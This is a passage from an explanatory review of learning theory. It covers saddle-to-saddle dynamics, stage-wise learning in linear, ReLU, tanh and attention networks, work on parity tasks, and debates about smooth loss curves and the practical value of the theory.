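Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, ask what a network needs in order to learn in stages. They divide a layer into units, which are hidden neurons in a fully connected network, kernels (small filters applied at every position) in a convolutional network, or heads in an attention layer. The number of *effective units* is the fewest units the same architecture would need to compute the network's current function. For example, a linear network with a thousand hidden neurons has one effective unit on the first plateau after the origin.

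A narrow network's stationary points carry over to wider networks. If we copy a unit and split its output weight between the original and the copy, the function stays the same and the gradient stays zero. The best function that one unit can compute therefore also corresponds to a stationary point in a network with a thousand units, usually a saddle.

Gradient flow also preserves certain relations between units. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so their weights stay equal. In a ReLU network without constant offsets, two neurons whose weights are positive multiples of each other remain so. In a linear network, any linear dependence between neurons persists. The weights that satisfy such a relation form an *invariant manifold*, a surface in weight space that gradient flow never leaves. On this surface, the network behaves like a narrower one.

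During a stage of learning, the network can then move from one saddle to the next along a manifold on which it acts as if it had one more unit. Each stage typically raises the rank of a linear network by one, or adds a kink to the function of a ReLU network, a kernel to a convolutional network, or a head to an attention layer.

So far, this shows only that such paths exist. Training stays close to one only if part of the network grows much faster than the rest, and Zhang and colleagues find two ways this can happen. In linear networks, some directions grow faster than others because the target's modes differ in strength, as in the staircase for several neurons. In *linear self-attention*, which omits the softmax step, some heads grow faster because they started larger.

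The second mechanism comes from the way a head multiplies its own query and key weights. A simple equation with the same behaviour is dv/dt = v², whose solution is

v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t)

A unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at t = 99. By then, a unit that started at 0.008 has only reached 0.04. Under the linear equation dv/dt = v, the second unit would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1. Small initial differences between heads therefore grow into large ones, even if all the modes of the target are equally strong.

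Zhang and colleagues used this difference to make predictions, which they tested on targets with three modes:

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Modes of equal strength | Only the plateau at the origin remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |
| Larger random initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

More heads shorten the plateaus because the largest of many random starting values lie closer together. In the example, a second unit that started at 0.0099 would already be at 0.5 when the first reached 1. A staircase in the loss therefore isn't enough to show that a network learns by the same mechanism as the linear model. Changing the width distinguishes the two mechanisms, at least in these small networks.

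The theory also predicts when the stages disappear. The tanh function is almost linear for small inputs, so a two-layer tanh network with small weights first develops rank-one weights, like a linear network. But the weights stop being proportional once the function bends, so nothing keeps the network near a one-unit solution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. A network with large random initial weights starts far from every manifold with few effective units, and its loss usually falls smoothly. A network also has no intermediate stages if one unit can fit the target, as in a linear network with a single output.

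However, large initial weights do not always remove the stages. If a linear network starts with large, low-rank weights, its loss falls exponentially at first and goes through plateaus later. If the initial rank is exactly what the target requires, the loss falls quickly and exponentially, but the learned weights are still low-rank. An exponential loss curve is therefore an unreliable sign of lazy learning.

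The results on stationary points and manifolds cover deep networks and ordinary softmax attention. The analysis of growth rates is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their input-side weights. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture. They leave open which layers of a transformer would gain units at each stage.

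### Stages in transformers

In 2023, Boix-Adserà and colleagues reported that transformers learn through gradual rank increase. Later papers describe in more detail what grows at each stage.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. The networks learned in stages, each adding an attention pattern for the most important group not yet learned. All the heads first concentrated on the dominant group, much as all the neurons of a linear network first align with the strongest mode. Later, different heads specialised in different groups. In linear networks, by contrast, gradient flow does not tend to give each mode its own neuron.

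The number of stages a network completed depended on the size of the training set. Yüksel and colleagues proved that learning converges in stages for a simplified model that amounts to factorising a tensor, an array with more than two indices, but the evidence for transformers is experimental.

*Focus and Dilution* (2026) studies a simplified attention model whose weights start at size ε. The weights outside the attention scores condense into a rank-one structure after a time of order ln(1/ε), the same logarithm as for the single neuron. The query and key weights, which determine how much attention each position receives, stay at order ε throughout this stage. The linear term in their equation is zero at the origin, so they can only start to grow once the other weights have moved. The single-neuron picture therefore describes only the weights outside the attention scores during this stage.

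These experiments and proofs concern artificial tasks and simplified models. They make sequential learning plausible in transformers, but they don't establish that large language models acquire their abilities this way.

### Theorems for nonlinear networks

Some nonlinear networks learn in the same way as linear ones. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2024) studies two-layer ReLU networks without biases, the constants that neurons ordinarily add to their input. The data must be symmetric, meaning that x and −x are equally common and the target output changes sign when the input does. If the initial weights are also small, the network follows the linear equations at exactly half the speed.

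To see where the half comes from, write the ReLU function as

ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|

The terms with |z| can cancel between neurons whose output weights have opposite signs, leaving half the output of a linear network. Each neuron is active on only half of the inputs, so by symmetry its gradient is also halved. If we divide both layers of weights by √2, the rescaled weights obey the linear equations with time running at half speed. An earlier experiment had measured a slowdown by a factor of about two. A single ReLU neuron can't behave this way because it outputs zero for half of the inputs, so the smallest equivalent network has two neurons.

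This equivalence also limits what we can learn from experiments on symmetric data. Two-layer ReLU networks without biases can compute only a linear function plus an even one, which has the same value at x and −x. If the target changes sign with the input, the networks can use only the linear part. They must then agree with linear theory, so their agreement is weak evidence about ReLU networks in general.

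For smooth activation functions, the agreement is approximate and temporary. In a linear network, gradient flow conserves the imbalance between neighbouring layers. Rawal and DeWeese show that with an activation function σ it drifts at a rate that depends on

zσ′(z) − σ(z)

where z is the input to a neuron. For tanh, this is about −⅔z³, which at z = 0.1 is less than 1% of z. The layers therefore remain nearly balanced until the network has left the origin, and this makes it possible to carry over the linear escape times.

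The escape time is inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the vector of correlations between the output and the inputs. Rawal and DeWeese tested this on networks with one output, using images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They fitted the one unknown constant to a single MNIST condition, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times for four kinds of target on both datasets and for several initial scales. It also worked for targets made from the class labels, with a separately fitted constant. The predictions remained accurate when they replaced gradient flow with ordinary or stochastic gradient descent.

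If the target combines several nonlinear features, they all grow together in fixed proportions during this escape in a network with one output, rather than in stages. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which a network with one output has only one direction of correlation to follow from the origin. The theorem gives no escape time if Γ is zero, and it stops applying once the activation functions depart noticeably from linear.

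In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) study the whole of training, rather than the first escape, in a two-layer network with K outputs, white inputs and a fixed output layer. When the initial input weights are small and have perpendicular columns, they bound how much each step can change the weights outside a fixed subspace of about 2K dimensions. The initial weights and the first gradient determine this subspace. The bound is informative only if the gradient's leading directions stay close to their initial ones or the gradient becomes small.

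In the experiments, almost all of the change did fall inside the subspace, including in four-layer networks. The effect was weaker with ReLU than with smooth activation functions, and weaker with Adam and Muon than with stochastic gradient descent.

Xu and colleagues then built much narrower networks that start training in the predicted subspace but can leave it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, a network with 20 dimensions per layer performed almost as well as one with all 784. Starting the narrow network in a random subspace of the same size led to a much worse solution. In an image classifier whose convolutional layers were frozen, narrowing the final layers lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, but doubling the number of dimensions recovered much of the lost accuracy.

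These results support the low-rank part of the linear picture for smooth networks. They don't show whether the modes are learned in order, because weights can stay in a small subspace while all the modes in it grow at once.

### Initial weights of ordinary size

Most of the theory assumes that training starts from very small weights. Standard practice is to start with weights of about one over the square root of the layer's width, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. As Simon and colleagues explain, very wide networks that start this way become lazy, which would make saddles irrelevant to them.

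Defenders of the theory can answer that the output's size matters as well as the weights'. Dividing the last layer's weights by the width, instead of by its square root, makes the initial output almost zero and forces the hidden layers to change. The *Maximal Update Parameterization*, a set of rules for scaling weights and step sizes with width, uses this idea. It lets developers tune the step size on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

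That answers the objection about lazy training, but a network can have a small output without being near the saddle at the origin, because its hidden weights can still be large. Simon and colleagues associate the greedy learning of modes with even smaller scales. They also cite evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

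Experiments with larger starting weights suggest that the order of learning is more robust than the plateaus. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, starting weights of intermediate size blurred the plateaus, but the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted sequence of modes with the standard word2vec initialisation. Neither study establishes whether large transformers learn in the same way.

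### Features that a linear network cannot represent

A linear network can't compute a parity, which is whether the number of ones among a few chosen bits is odd or even. It therefore seems a poor guide to networks whose main achievement is to find such features. Nam and colleagues reply with a model that receives the features ready-made:

f(x) = Σ aₖbₖgₖ(x)

Each function gₖ computes one parity, and only the weights aₖ and bₖ are trained. If they start small and equal, each product aₖbₖ follows the usual S-curve, and the products for the parities that occur most often in the data grow first.

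This model was compared with a two-layer ReLU network that had to discover the parities itself. Both were tested on a mixture of parity tasks whose frequencies follow a power law. After calibration on the first task alone, the model closely matched the point at which the network learned the later ones, whether the limiting factor was training time, the amount of data or the number of parameters.

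The match is evidence about timing, because the calibration used none of the later tasks. But the model leaves out the search for the parities, and the calibrated constants have to stand in for it. The theory of saddle escape doesn't explain this search either. If the bits are random and equally likely to be 0 or 1, a parity of two or more bits has no correlation with any single bit, so Γ is zero. Multiplying layers can explain when a feature grows once the network has begun to form it, but explaining how the network begins to form a nonlinear feature requires a different theory.

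### Smooth loss curves

Large models usually have smooth loss curves, without visible steps. Supporters of the sequential picture reply that many small steps can blur together, as they do in large linear networks, and the parity model predicts the shape of the resulting curve. Let the frequency of the kth task be proportional to k^(−(α+1)), with α > 0. The wait before a task's S-curve is inversely proportional to its frequency, so by time t the network has learned the tasks up to roughly

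k ∝ t^(1/(α+1))

The tasks that remain contribute a loss proportional to k^(−α), which gives

L ∝ t^(−α/(α+1))

With α = 1, the loss halves each time the training time quadruples. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the total loss would be a straight line, even though the network learns each task abruptly.

The reply is sound, but it makes the total loss nearly useless as a test. As in the earlier comparison of depths, a model with no hidden layer also produces a power law if its inputs have suitably unequal variances, even though each component approaches its target without a plateau. To find out whether the components have plateaus, we have to measure them separately, as the parity experiment did with individual tasks and the word2vec study did with singular values. Nobody has a complete list of the components to track in a large language model.

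### Was the mathematics necessary?

Some sceptics accept many of these findings but doubt that the mathematics contributed much. They think learning theory has mostly explained what experiments had already shown, and that engineers who train large language models have found little use for it. The usual counterexample is the Maximal Update Parameterization, but the sceptics point out that researchers can find much the same scaling rules by experiment or from a short calculation with a multilayer linear network.

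That last point favours simple solvable models, since a multilayer linear network is one, but it counts against the more elaborate theories built on them. Some of the results above also go beyond explaining known facts. The formula for M raised the score of direct factorisation on the analogy test from 8.4% to 66.3%, or from 50.6% compared with the better version of PMI. The equations for attention heads led to the prediction that extra heads would shorten plateaus while extra neurons in a linear network would not. Both results would have been hard to guess from the shape of a loss curve.

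However, neither result changes how anyone trains a frontier model, and word2vec dates from 2013. The sceptics have the stronger case on practical value so far, though hyperparameter scaling is a partial exception. Some of them also conclude that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about language models, the missing explanation probably lies in the structure of the data. The word2vec study fits that view quite well, because once the training dynamics were solved, what the model learned depended almost entirely on the word statistics in M.
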